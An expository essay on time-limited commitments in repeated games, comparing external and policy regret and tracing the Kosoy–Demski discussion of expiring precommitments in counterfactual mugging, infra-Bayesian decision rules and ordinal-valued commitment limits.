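# Time-limited commitments in repeated games and how to evaluate them by regret

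## What it means to bind oneself, and how regret is measured

A commitment device is anything that removes or penalises an agent's later options so that the agent sticks to a plan it chose earlier. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give everyday examples: a seller leaves the negotiating to a salesperson, a shop announces its prices in the newspaper, and an airline lists a few options on its web page, which rules out discussing any others.

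A time-limited commitment is certain to end after finitely many rounds, and the agent may then choose again. Whether it serves the agent better than a permanent commitment, or than none, depends largely on what other parties do while it lasts. Comparing these options requires a setting in which the same parties meet many times, which game theory calls a repeated game, and a measure of how well an agent has done. The measure used here is regret, which comes from online learning, the study of agents that choose and learn round by round.

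### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision in every round. They all pick an action, such as "cooperate", at the same time, and each receives a payoff that depends on everyone's picks. The history is the record of all the picks so far. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as a rule that assigns a probability to each action for every possible history. For example, "cooperate until the other player defects" is a strategy.

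There are two usual ways to add up payoffs. The first counts every round equally up to a horizon T, the number of rounds being evaluated. The second multiplies a payoff by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay, so a payoff of 3 two rounds away is worth 3γ² now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that γ can represent either impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round, with little mathematical difference between the two.

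The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

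Repetition can change this, because each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. In theory, it does not if both players know which round is the last. No later round can reward or punish what they do in that round, so both defect. Their play in the round before it therefore cannot affect the last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument relies on strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality. In practice, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the final few rounds.

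Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for the repeated game. A player using it cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Against such a player constant cooperation earns 3 per round, while constant defection earns 5 once and 1 ever after. In an endless game with discounting the totals are 3/(1−γ) and 5 + γ/(1−γ), which puts cooperation ahead whenever γ is above one half. (Defecting and cooperating by turns earns 5, 0, 5, 0, and beats constant cooperation only if γ is below two thirds.)

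### Gaining from fewer options

An agent facing a fixed world, with settled preferences, can ignore an option it does not want. Two papers from the mid-1950s showed cases where this is not true. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows the true value can hold out for more. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays above $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows of the bet must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet fails if the seller does not know of it or can pay the third party to cancel it. If the seller has also made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale. In one of Schelling's variants, the commitment is temporary because the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised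 $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. This works as well as a permanent commitment if the seller cannot wait that long.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) treats the case in which the other party is the same person at a later date. Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to spread over time and weights satisfactions by their distance from the present. Strotz proved that the consumer will confirm the original plan at every later review only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as γ, γ², γ³ do. With any other pattern, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 may change between 1956 and 1957, and the consumer then abandons the plan although nothing unexpected has happened. A consumer who foresees this can precommit by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them, or can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow,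 which Strotz called consistent planning. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep options open.

A commitment scheme specifies what an agent may bind itself to, for how long, and when it must fix the commitment's length. Without commitment, the agent chooses afresh in every round, while under full commitment it chooses a plan for all future rounds at the start and cannot revise it. The plan can vary the agent's actions in response to the other player, as tit-for-tat does. When several players have commitment devices, Kalai and colleagues call the set of devices voluntary if each player can still choose to play the game without any commitment.

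Time-limited commitment lies between permanent commitment and none, and Strotz's paper already describes it. His consumer reviews the plan at intervals and follows each plan only until the next review, when he replaces it. The resulting path consists of the opening stretches of successive plans, most of which he never finishes. In a footnote, Strotz treated all deliberate action as precommitment over successive intervals, if the intervals are short enough. On that view, an agent with no commitment is one who commits for a very short time. In his own model, with certainty and a constant discount rate, the spacing of the reviews makes no difference because every review confirms the old plan. The spacing matters when the agent learns something between reviews or when somebody else is reacting.

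### External regret and policy regret

Regret is the difference between what an agent could have earned and what it did earn. The difficulty lies in "could have earned". Write a₁, …, aₜ for the agent's actions up to round t, and uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for its payoff in that round. The payoff depends on the whole sequence because the opponent may have reacted to any part of it. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, define external regret as

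R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

and policy regret as

P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

with both sums running from round 1 to round T, and with expected values where the agent randomises. The last term is the same in both and is simply what the agent got. For external regret, one changes the action in round t and leaves everything before it alone, so the opponent's actual moves stand. For policy regret, one supposes that the agent had played a from the start and counts how the opponent would have reacted to that.

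If the opponent does not react to the agent, such as the weather, the two formulas give the same number. They can differ in an adaptive environment, where the behaviour of the opponent or the world depends on the agent's earlier actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), which introduced the term policy regret, points out that the external benchmark then describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the agent plays another.

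A hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat show how large the gap can be.

| The agent's play | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The constant defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Constant cooperation against those moves would have earned 3, and no fixed action would have beaten defection, so external regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated throughout and the agent would have earned 300. The shortfall is 196, or 2T − 4 over T rounds, which is just under 2 per round. The constant cooperator has no such shortfall, but its external regret is 200, because defecting against the opponent's 100 cooperative moves would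 have earned 500 instead of 300.

An agent that minimises external regret will therefore give up the play that earns 300 for the play that earns 104. De Farias and Megiddo write in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that the usual learning algorithms behave this way. Such an algorithm chooses among experts, which are strategies it can follow. If one expert always defects, it does at least as well as any other against every fixed sequence of the opponent's moves, so the algorithm learns to defect. Liu and colleagues write that when two learners both minimise external regret, their average play in the Prisoner's Dilemma converges to mutual defection. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider an action that always provokes the opponent into making the next round as bad as possible, whatever the agent then does. An agent that keeps repeating this action has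 almost no external regret, because every alternative then looks equally bad.

Policy regret also depends on which alternatives the comparison includes. The formula above includes only fixed actions. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth earns 302. If the comparison includes that strategy, a player who always cooperates has a policy regret of 2. This wider definition measures the shortfall against the best fixed strategy, again counting the opponent's reactions. Some papers call this adaptive regret. Liu and colleagues also let the comparison strategy change over time, within limits.

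### What sublinear regret promises

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that regret per round goes to zero as T increases. Regret of √T and regret of T^(2/3) are both sublinear. Over a million rounds, the first comes to 1,000, or 0.001 per round, and the second to 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The constant defector's policy regret of 2T − 4 is linear, so it does not shrink per round as the game gets longer.

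A no-regret guarantee applies to the long-run average, so an agent can do very badly in the first thousand of a million rounds and still satisfy it. The guarantee is of little use to an agent that discounts future payoffs. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first hundred rounds carry about 63 per cent of the total weight in an infinitely repeated game. Small regret also does not ensure a good payoff, because the benchmark itself may be poor.

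Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that, against some opponents, any play with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and vice versa. Tit-for-tat is one such opponent. Each time the agent cooperates, it forgoes at least 1 against the opponent's actual move, so sublinear external regret requires the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates to approach zero. The agent's average payoff then falls towards 1, and its policy regret rises towards 2 per round. Conversely, an agent with sublinear policy regret must average about 3, which requires frequent cooperation and therefore makes its external regret linear.

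The same paper has a more reassuring result for when both players are learners. If both use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, both also have sublinear policy regret. Stable means roughly that changing the last few moves an algorithm observed hardly alters what it does next. (Tit-for-tat is as unstable as a strategy can be, since changing one move changes the reply.) It is not obvious how reassuring this result is, because two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma still end up defecting, at 1 per round. Their policy regret is low because the theorem defines it using changes of action over only the last few rounds, which is too brief a change to have persuaded the other player to cooperate. Liu and colleagues object to the stability assumption on similar grounds, since it takes away much of the opponent's capacity to respond.

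### The price of a longer commitment

A longer commitment gives others more time to respond, but it also increases the loss if the commitment is a mistake. The first effect matters even against tit-for-tat. The memory bound m is the number of the agent's past actions that can affect the environment's present behaviour, and for tit-for-tat it is one. Suppose an agent has been defecting and tries cooperating for a single round. It gets 0 because the opponent is still copying its last defection. When it returns to defecting, it gets 5 because the opponent is now copying its cooperation. Judging each round separately therefore makes defection look better. De Farias and Megiddo argue that the older algorithms fail because they cannot connect the opponent's cooperative moves with their own.

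If the agent instead cooperates for k rounds, it gets 0 in the first round and 3 in each round after that. This averages 1.5 per round over two rounds and 2.7 over ten, compared with 1 from steady defection. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) generalizes this to opponents with bounded memory. Once the learner has played the same policy for m episodes in a row, the opponent responds as if the learner had always played it. Policy regret compares the learner's results with what a fixed policy would earn against such responses. Against an opponent with bounded memory, an agent that keeps each policy for long enough can make policy regret sublinear, though at a worse rate.

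The second effect appears if the other player always defects instead of using tit-for-tat. Each round of cooperation then earns 0 where defection would have earned 1, so a one-round trial loses 1 and a ten-round trial loses 10. An agent fully committed to cooperating may know by the third round that it has made a mistake, but it will keep losing 1 in every round up to T.

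## Precommitments that expire: the repeated counterfactual mugging

An agent that commits before it knows much may commit to the wrong thing. Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski argued about this in August 2019, in the comments under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy, a learning theorist, proposed precommitment as a way for a learning agent to handle the counterfactual mugging puzzle. Demski asked what would happen to an agent that precommitted too early, and Kosoy answered that the precommitments have to expire. The exchange is informal and has no proofs, but it contains most of the argument for a time limit.

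### Newcomb's problem, once and repeatedly

Counterfactual mugging is a relative of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor, usually called Omega, sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows the rules and that Omega is rarely wrong. Taking both boxes ("two-boxing") yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), whatever Omega has already put in them. Yet agents who one-box nearly always get the $1,000,000.

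Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the boxes' contents, recommends one-boxing. If the agent can see whether the second box is full before choosing, both theories recommend taking both boxes, and both kinds of agent would then want a commitment device. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts their expected winnings at about $11,000 without a binding promise to one-box and $990,010 with one, given a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time.

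Kosoy thought this debate started from the wrong assumption, that the agent already has a complete model of Omega. A realistic agent has to learn how Omega behaves by meeting it many times. Kosoy argued that in the repeated game, any reinforcement learning algorithm (a trial-and-error learner that does more of whatever has been rewarded) converges to one-boxing, because one-boxing earns more money. The learner comes to treat its choice as the cause of the million, although Omega filled the box before the choice.

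"Any" is too strong, because the result depends on how Omega predicts. Kosoy noted later in the exchange that if an agent randomises, a perfect predictor needs access to its random bits, and that the problem gets harder if Omega responds only to the agent's probability of one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller payoffs that show why. Suppose the transparent box holds $1, and Omega puts $10 in the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The agent then averages 10p dollars on days when it one-boxes and 10p + 1 on days when it two-boxes. A learner that compares the two actions always finds two-boxing a dollar better, drifts towards it, and ends up with $1 a day instead of $10. The paper cites an earlier result that learners of this type can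 settle only on "ratifiable" policies, whose actions still look best given how the environment reacts to the policy. These need not be the policies that earn the most.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks for $100. Omega would have given the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly, and the agent will never meet it again.

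Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains nothing. Before the toss, though, an agent disposed to pay can expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and an agent disposed to refuse can expect nothing. Anyone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, after which paying $100 is the cheaper course. Nesov closes this route by letting the agent hear of the game only after the toss. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both advise refusal. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever policy looked best before it observed anything, advises payment.

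Repetition helps a learner much less here than in Newcomb's problem. After tails, the agent either pays $100 or refuses and loses nothing. After heads, it has no choice to make and receives either $10,000 or nothing. A learner that credits each payoff to the action it took in that round will find that paying always costs $100. It will learn to refuse, and from then on it will receive nothing after heads either. To learn to pay, it would have to discover that its payoff after heads depends on what it would have done after tails. Kosoy objected that the learner considers no such hypothesis, and that it is unclear how any agent could learn this from observation.

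That is slightly too pessimistic. An agent that paid after every tails for a hundred rounds and then refused for a hundred would see about fifty prizes in the first hundred and none in the second. But it would have to keep each policy long enough to notice the difference, and compare whole stretches of play instead of single actions. Kosoy has since accepted that trial and error over whole policies can work, but objects that it ignores regularities a better learner would exploit.

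Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an agent who meets Omega regularly should pay, because paying improves its chance of getting the $10,000 next time. This is right if Omega predicts from the agent's past conduct. Omega then acts much like a tit-for-tat opponent, and the agent can learn by ordinary experiment that paying improves its chances. In Kosoy's version, Omega responds directly to the agent's policy, so a single payment today does not affect tomorrow's prize unless it reflects a change of policy.

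### What a promise makes testable

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent make a binding promise before the toss. The agent then acts in every round, whichever way the coin falls, and receives the payoff afterward. The agent can compare the rounds in which it promised with those in which it did not.

| Before the toss | Heads | Tails | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent promises to pay; Omega rewards payers | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
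| Agent makes no promise and would refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent promises to pay; no reward exists | 0 | −$100 | −$50 |

After the learner makes a promise, a single toss that lands heads shows whether the reward exists. The chance of ten tosses without heads is only 1 in 1,024, so the learner can easily find out whether the reward exists, which it couldn't do before.

The promise also changes the problem. Nesov's agent has to decide after the coin lands tails, in a game it had never heard of, whereas Kosoy's agent chooses before each toss in a repeated game it can study. Someone who thinks the puzzle is about what to do once the coin has landed will say that Kosoy has answered a different question. Kosoy's view was that the original question makes sense for a learner only if the learner can find out that Omega behaves as described.

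### Why the promise has to end

Demski was not sure the solution was satisfying. An agent that can precommit might make "stupid precommitments early", before it had learned enough to make reasonable ones, and permanently harm itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises the same difficulty for updateless decision theory. Doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of new possibilities over time, so the earlier self did not know enough to make all the decisions.

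Kosoy's reply was one sentence: "The precommitments have to expire after some finite time."

The third line of the table shows the benefit of a time limit. Suppose Omega collects $100 after tails and never pays anyone after heads. A promise to pay then costs an average of $50 a round, so a promise that lasts L rounds costs $50L on average, or $500 for ten rounds. A permanent promise costs an average of $50T over a horizon of T rounds, or $50 million for a million rounds. A time-limited mistake therefore adds a fixed amount to the agent's regret, while a permanent one makes regret grow linearly with T. Discounting caps the permanent loss at an average present value of $50/(1 − γ), which is $5,000 when γ is 0.99.

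Demski's worry is serious because an agent that doesn't know whether the reward exists has good reason to make the promise. If it thinks the reward exists with probability q, the promise is worth 4,950q − 50(1 − q) dollars a round, which is positive for any q above 1 per cent. If q is 2 per cent, a permanent promise is worth $50 a round in expectation, but 49 times out of 50 the agent pays for ever and gets nothing. An agent that promises one round at a time can stop after the first heads that brings no prize. It will see an average of one tails before then, so the mistake costs it about $100 in total. If the reward turns out to be real, it still collects the full $4,950 a round.

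In this game, a promise longer than one round has no advantage, because the promise only has to cover the toss and the collection. Longer terms matter when the agent can rarely bind itself, or when a long time passes between the toss and Omega's visit.

The $50 figure also applies only to the mistake of promising to pay an Omega who never rewards anyone. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. An agent that has promised to pay loses $10,000 each time No-mega turns up instead of Omega, 200 times as much. If each visitor is No-mega with probability p, promising beats refusing only when 4,950(1 − p) is greater than 10,000p, which means p is below about one third. The agent can estimate p by watching who comes, and a short promise limits its possible losses until it has done so.

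Kosoy added that an expiry date does not protect an agent from traps, in which a single act does damage that outlasts the commitment, and called traps a separate problem. Demski agreed that expiring commitments lead to the right behavior in most cases, except in commitment races, in which several agents hurry to bind themselves first. He also disliked the arbitrary cutoff. Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose any finite cutoff as it went along, and Demski sketched several ways of doing this.

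The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* recommends one unlimited "great commitment", with no expiry date, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The agent should make it as early as possible. This meets part of Demski's objection, because the agent binds itself to a rule and works out afresh what the rule requires in each new situation. The essay applies the rule to a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which the agent can see a live bomb in the left box and a harmless glitter bomb in the right one. Omega, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, puts the live bomb in the left box only after predicting that the agent will choose the right one. The committed agent takes the left box and burns to death, because the policy of going left would almost certainly have spared it a few hours of cleaning. The great commitment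 deals with situations the agent had not foreseen, but it is less clear how it would help an agent whose early beliefs about predictors were false. An expiry date limits the damage from that error.

### A weak predictor and an impatient agent

Demski then asked about a repeated Newcomb's problem with a predictor much weaker than the agent, concerned that the agent might settle on two-boxing or never settle at all. Kosoy answered that the agent will one-box if the predictor learns from its past choices, because the agent can model such a predictor and will see that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor instead examines the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent will two-box. Kosoy also doubted that the problem was fair when the predictor reasons about code in this way. The extreme example, offered half in jest, is a one-line program that always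 defects, with a code comment explaining that it defects only because it knows you will.

Demski made the case harder by giving the agent a steep discount rate and long gaps between meetings. The simplest predictor that learns fills the box if the agent one-boxed last time. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 at the next meeting, k rounds later, so it is worthwhile only if γᵏ is greater than 1/1000, where γ is the discount factor per round. With γ at 0.9, that holds for gaps of up to 65 rounds. With longer gaps, the agent does best by two-boxing every time.

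Kosoy accepted that an agent that prefers a small gain now to a large one later will act on that preference. But if the agent can make a promise that the predictor sees, it will take both boxes today and promise to take only one next time, when the million will then be there. With meetings 100 rounds apart, the promise is worth about $27 after discounting. That is too little to justify giving up $1,000 today, but the promise costs nothing today and only has to last through the next meeting.

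Demski felt that the problem was something other than impatience. The agent wants to bind its next choice and would undo the binding if it could. Strotz's result rules out such a change of mind at a constant discount rate, but his consumer faced no predictor. Here the reward for the plan arrives before the agent has to carry it out, so by then it gains nothing by following through. Demski thought that the two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and regret not having followed it, and that the right definition of regret would allow a learner to one-box. He pointed out that the same difficulty arises for a patient agent that knows it is facing its last such problem, and that the reasoning then extends backwards through the earlier rounds.

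Kosoy was more interested in agents with very little discounting, because an agent that starts out ignorant has to learn, and one that discounts steeply has no time to. In reply, Demski proposed letting both parties think before the first round, so that even a slow predictor might get that round right. Kosoy objected that a much more powerful agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski agreed that this was possible but answered that the agent has no motive to do it. It could instead decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its thinking.

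Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described a setting in which an agent could learn to do it. The predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and simulates it. The simulation succeeds as long as the agent runs no program too computationally demanding for the predictor to simulate. If it fails, the predictor may defect. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the predictor cooperates when the agent avoids demanding programs and cooperates too. Limiting its own computation gives the agent a commitment device that lasts one round and needs no third party to enforce it.

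Kosoy never claimed that a sophisticated agent must be able to precommit, and was not convinced that counterfactual mugging is a "fair" problem, meaning one that any such agent should be able to solve. An agent that expected to meet such problems could always build a successor that could precommit. Demski was also unsure what to demand of a rational agent when doing well requires precommitment.

### Learning the answer without a device

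Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism, working with Alexander Appel from 2020 onwards. In this theory, the agent can pay Omega without any promise. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities open by specifying a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set.

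Kosoy had already used the idea in 2019, under the name of incomplete models, for a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter only if exactly one of these is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent who pays never finds termites after a letter, so payment seems to prevent them. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, termites come with probability p and cost c. The correct hypothesis guarantees the agent a payoff of −pc per round if it refuses to pay. The rival hypothesis, that paying prevents termites, fits everything the agent sees, but it leaves open whether a letter will come, so it guarantees only −c. A learner that follows the hypothesis with the best guarantee ends up refusing to pay.

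Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. Kosoy was a little more guarded in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), describing the resulting behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside Omega's prediction.

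In 2025 Kosoy set out a simpler form of the decision rule, which can be applied to counterfactual mugging by hand. An outcome's loss is how far it falls short of the best outcome, so receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0, receiving nothing is a loss of $10,000, and paying $100 is a loss of $10,100. The agent considers two worlds. In one, Omega predicts payment and the agent pays after tails. In the other, Omega predicts refusal and the agent refuses after tails. The agent evaluates each policy by the larger of its expected losses in the two worlds, counting the loss as zero for any course of events in which it would act against the policy, since those events cannot happen.

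If the policy is to pay, the expected loss in the world where payment is predicted is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050. In the world where refusal is predicted, heads costs $10,000, but tails contradicts the policy and counts as zero, so the expected loss is $5,000. The worse of the two is $5,050. If the policy is to refuse, the world where refusal is predicted costs $10,000 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The agent therefore pays, and the calculation doesn't rely on any promise made before the toss. The $5,050 loss is $10,000 minus the familiar $4,950.

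A single round is not always enough. Kosoy's theorem is that the rule recommends the same policy as functional decision theory once a problem repeats often enough, provided the problem is pseudocausal (a somewhat weaker condition also works). A problem is pseudocausal if policies π and π′ give the same outcome probabilities whenever an agent following π is certain to behave in a way that also fits π′. This means that what happens cannot depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the coin lands tails half the time, and when it does, an agent that pays behaves differently from one that refuses.

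Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes can fail to be pseudocausal. Suppose Omega puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the second one full, so it never acts on that choice, but the choice still determines whether the million is there. If Omega sometimes fills the box for such an agent by mistake, the situation has a nonzero probability, the problem becomes pseudocausal, and the rule reaches the right policy after enough rounds.

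Kosoy has compared decision theories by asking whether their agents would want to precommit. A causal agent would in Newcomb's problem, and an evidential agent would in XOR blackmail. Under an idealised form of the new rule, an agent always has a policy available without precommitting that is at least as good as any commitment on offer, as long as the problem is pseudocausal. But Kosoy suspects that this idealised form is incompatible with learning, because tiny changes in probability can abruptly change what it recommends. Kosoy also acknowledges that adding the same constant to every loss can change what the ordinary form recommends.

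### Objections and the state of the work

One critic finds the solution to Newcomb's problem circular. In early versions of the theory, any agent that contradicted a prediction went to an imaginary state of infinite reward, which the worst-case rule then excluded. The critic asked why those cases couldn't simply be crossed out, and what the theory had contributed if its answer depended on an adjustment made by hand. Kosoy replied that newer versions don't use the imaginary state and, more importantly, that the puzzles test learning agents. Classical learners fail in some repeated games of this kind, while infra-Bayesian learners provably reach the best payoff in the pseudocausal ones.

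They also disagreed about transparent boxes. Kosoy thinks that nobody should expect success there, because a learner that observes something its hypothesis ruled out has to drop the hypothesis and so can't keep acting on it. The critic expects more of a learning agent, but Kosoy suspects that an impossibility theorem rules this out. This makes the doubt of 2019 more definite. Pseudocausality becomes part of the test for a fair problem, and counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy had been ready to exclude, now passes that test.

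The agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) also learn to one-box, but the paper rejects low regret as a requirement of rationality. It argues that requiring rational agents to randomise to keep regret low is implausible, and that minimising regret can even mean minimising the reward an agent actually receives. The constant defector against tit-for-tat is an example. This second objection is weaker against policy regret.

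Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. They ran it on Newcomb's problem with the $1 and $10 boxes, varying the predictor's accuracy α. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better once α exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that point. But it was given the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment confirms the decision rule but doesn't answer Kosoy's question of how an agent would come to know such things. The regret bounds for the agent are still linear.

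Worst-case reasoning can also increase regret. The same team tested this in a choice between two arms, where the higher-reward arm sometimes carried a rare loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent correctly assumed so, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 40, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were dangerous but the Bayesian agent wrongly assumed that nearly all were safe, its median regret was about 610, against 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

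*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner that picks an arm in each round while an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis permits for that arm. Regret is the shortfall against the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees, so a learner with no regret can still earn less than it might have in an environment kinder than the worst case. The paper's main algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T over T rounds. The paper also proves that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those is very unlikely.

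A simpler algorithm in the same paper holds each arm for a block of about T^(2/3) rounds to average out noise, and has regret of about T^(2/3). With both algorithms, the learner chooses its arm before it observes anything in the round. For counterfactual mugging to fit this form, the learner would have to choose between paying and refusing before the coin is tossed, which amounts to renewing the promise that Kosoy proposed in 2019 every round.

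## Three ways to set the limit: a number, a later date, an ordinal

To avoid an arbitrary cutoff, Kosoy had suggested that the agent choose any finite one as it went along. Demski listed some ways to do this in the comments under Finnveden's post. The agent could name a time limit when it makes the commitment, or name a date on which it will name the limit. It could also name an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past the finite numbers. It would then have to name a smaller ordinal in every round, and the commitment would end when no smaller one was left.

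The ordinal version includes the other two as special cases, so it is worth explaining what ordinals are.

### Counting past the finite numbers

The ordinals begin with the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The smallest ordinal greater than all of these is ω (omega), which is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The smallest ordinal greater than ω+k for every finite k is ω+ω, or ω·2, and the smallest greater than every ω·k is ω². There are far larger ordinals, but these are enough here.

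An ordinal such as ω+3 is a successor ordinal because it is one more than another ordinal, ω+2. Limit ordinals, such as ω, ω·2 and ω², have no ordinal immediately below them. Any ordinal smaller than ω is a finite number, such as 7 or a billion, and whichever one the agent picks, it could have picked a larger finite number.

Counting down through the ordinals always stops after finitely many steps, even though counting up can go on for ever. Every ordinal below ω² has the form ω·a + b, where a and b are finite. Of two such ordinals, the one with the larger a is larger, and b matters only if the a's are equal. A step down therefore either lowers b and leaves a alone, or lowers a and resets b to any finite number. While a stays the same, b can fall only finitely many times before it reaches 0, and then a has to fall. Since a is also finite, it can fall only finitely many times, so the countdown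 ends. A countdown from ω² itself also ends, because its first step lands on some ω·a + b.

A countdown through ordinals must end, because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member and an endless descending sequence would not have one. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), a machine learning paper, gives this argument in its short introduction to ordinals. Fractions would not guarantee that a commitment ends, because they can decrease forever, as in 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

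### Limits as countdowns

The limit can be a counter that the agent has to lower once every round while the commitment lasts. If the counter starts at 10 and falls by one each round, the commitment lasts ten rounds. A plain time limit is therefore a finite ordinal.

If the counter starts at ω+10, it reaches ω after ten rounds. In the next round the agent must name a finite number n, and the commitment then lasts n more rounds. This is Demski's idea of naming a date for naming the limit. In *Feasible Iteration of Feasible Learning Functionals*, Case, Kötzing and Paddock similarly describe counting down from ω+1 as one step followed by a free decision about how many more to allow.

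Kosoy's suggestion could mean two things. If the agent picks a finite number when it commits, it has an ordinary time limit, which can be any finite length. If it commits now and picks the number in the next round, its limit starts at the ordinal ω.

*Transfinite game values in infinite chess* (Evans and Hamkins, 2013) uses ordinals to measure how far a player is from winning on a chessboard without edges. In one position with value ω, White can force a win, but Black in effect announces how long it will take by choosing how far up the board to move a rook. White must then drive the black king all the way to the rook to give checkmate. From a position of value ω·3, Black makes three such announcements. He might say 547, hold out for 547 moves, say 2,013, hold out for that many, and then make a last announcement. From ω², he first announces how many announcements he will make.

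For example, a commitment could start at ω·2+3 in a game where each round contains one of Omega's coin tosses and the agent has promised to pay $100 after tails.

| Rounds | The counter falls | Does the agent choose? | Tosses seen before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | from ω·2+3 to ω·2 | No | |
| 4 | from ω·2 to ω+5 | Yes, any ordinal below ω·2 | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | from ω+5 to ω | No | |
| 10 | from ω to 1,000 | Yes, any finite number | 9 |
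| 11 to 1,010 | from 1,000 to 0 | No | |

The agent makes only two real choices in 1,010 rounds, both at limit ordinals. Before it chooses in round 4, it has a 7 in 8 chance of having seen heads, and so of knowing whether Omega's reward exists. Before it chooses in round 10, the chance is 511 in 512. If heads has already come up without a prize, the agent can name 0 in round 4 and end the mistake. If it has seen only tails, it can name something like ω+5 and wait for more evidence. Once it names 1,000, it can't react to anything that happens in the next thousand rounds.

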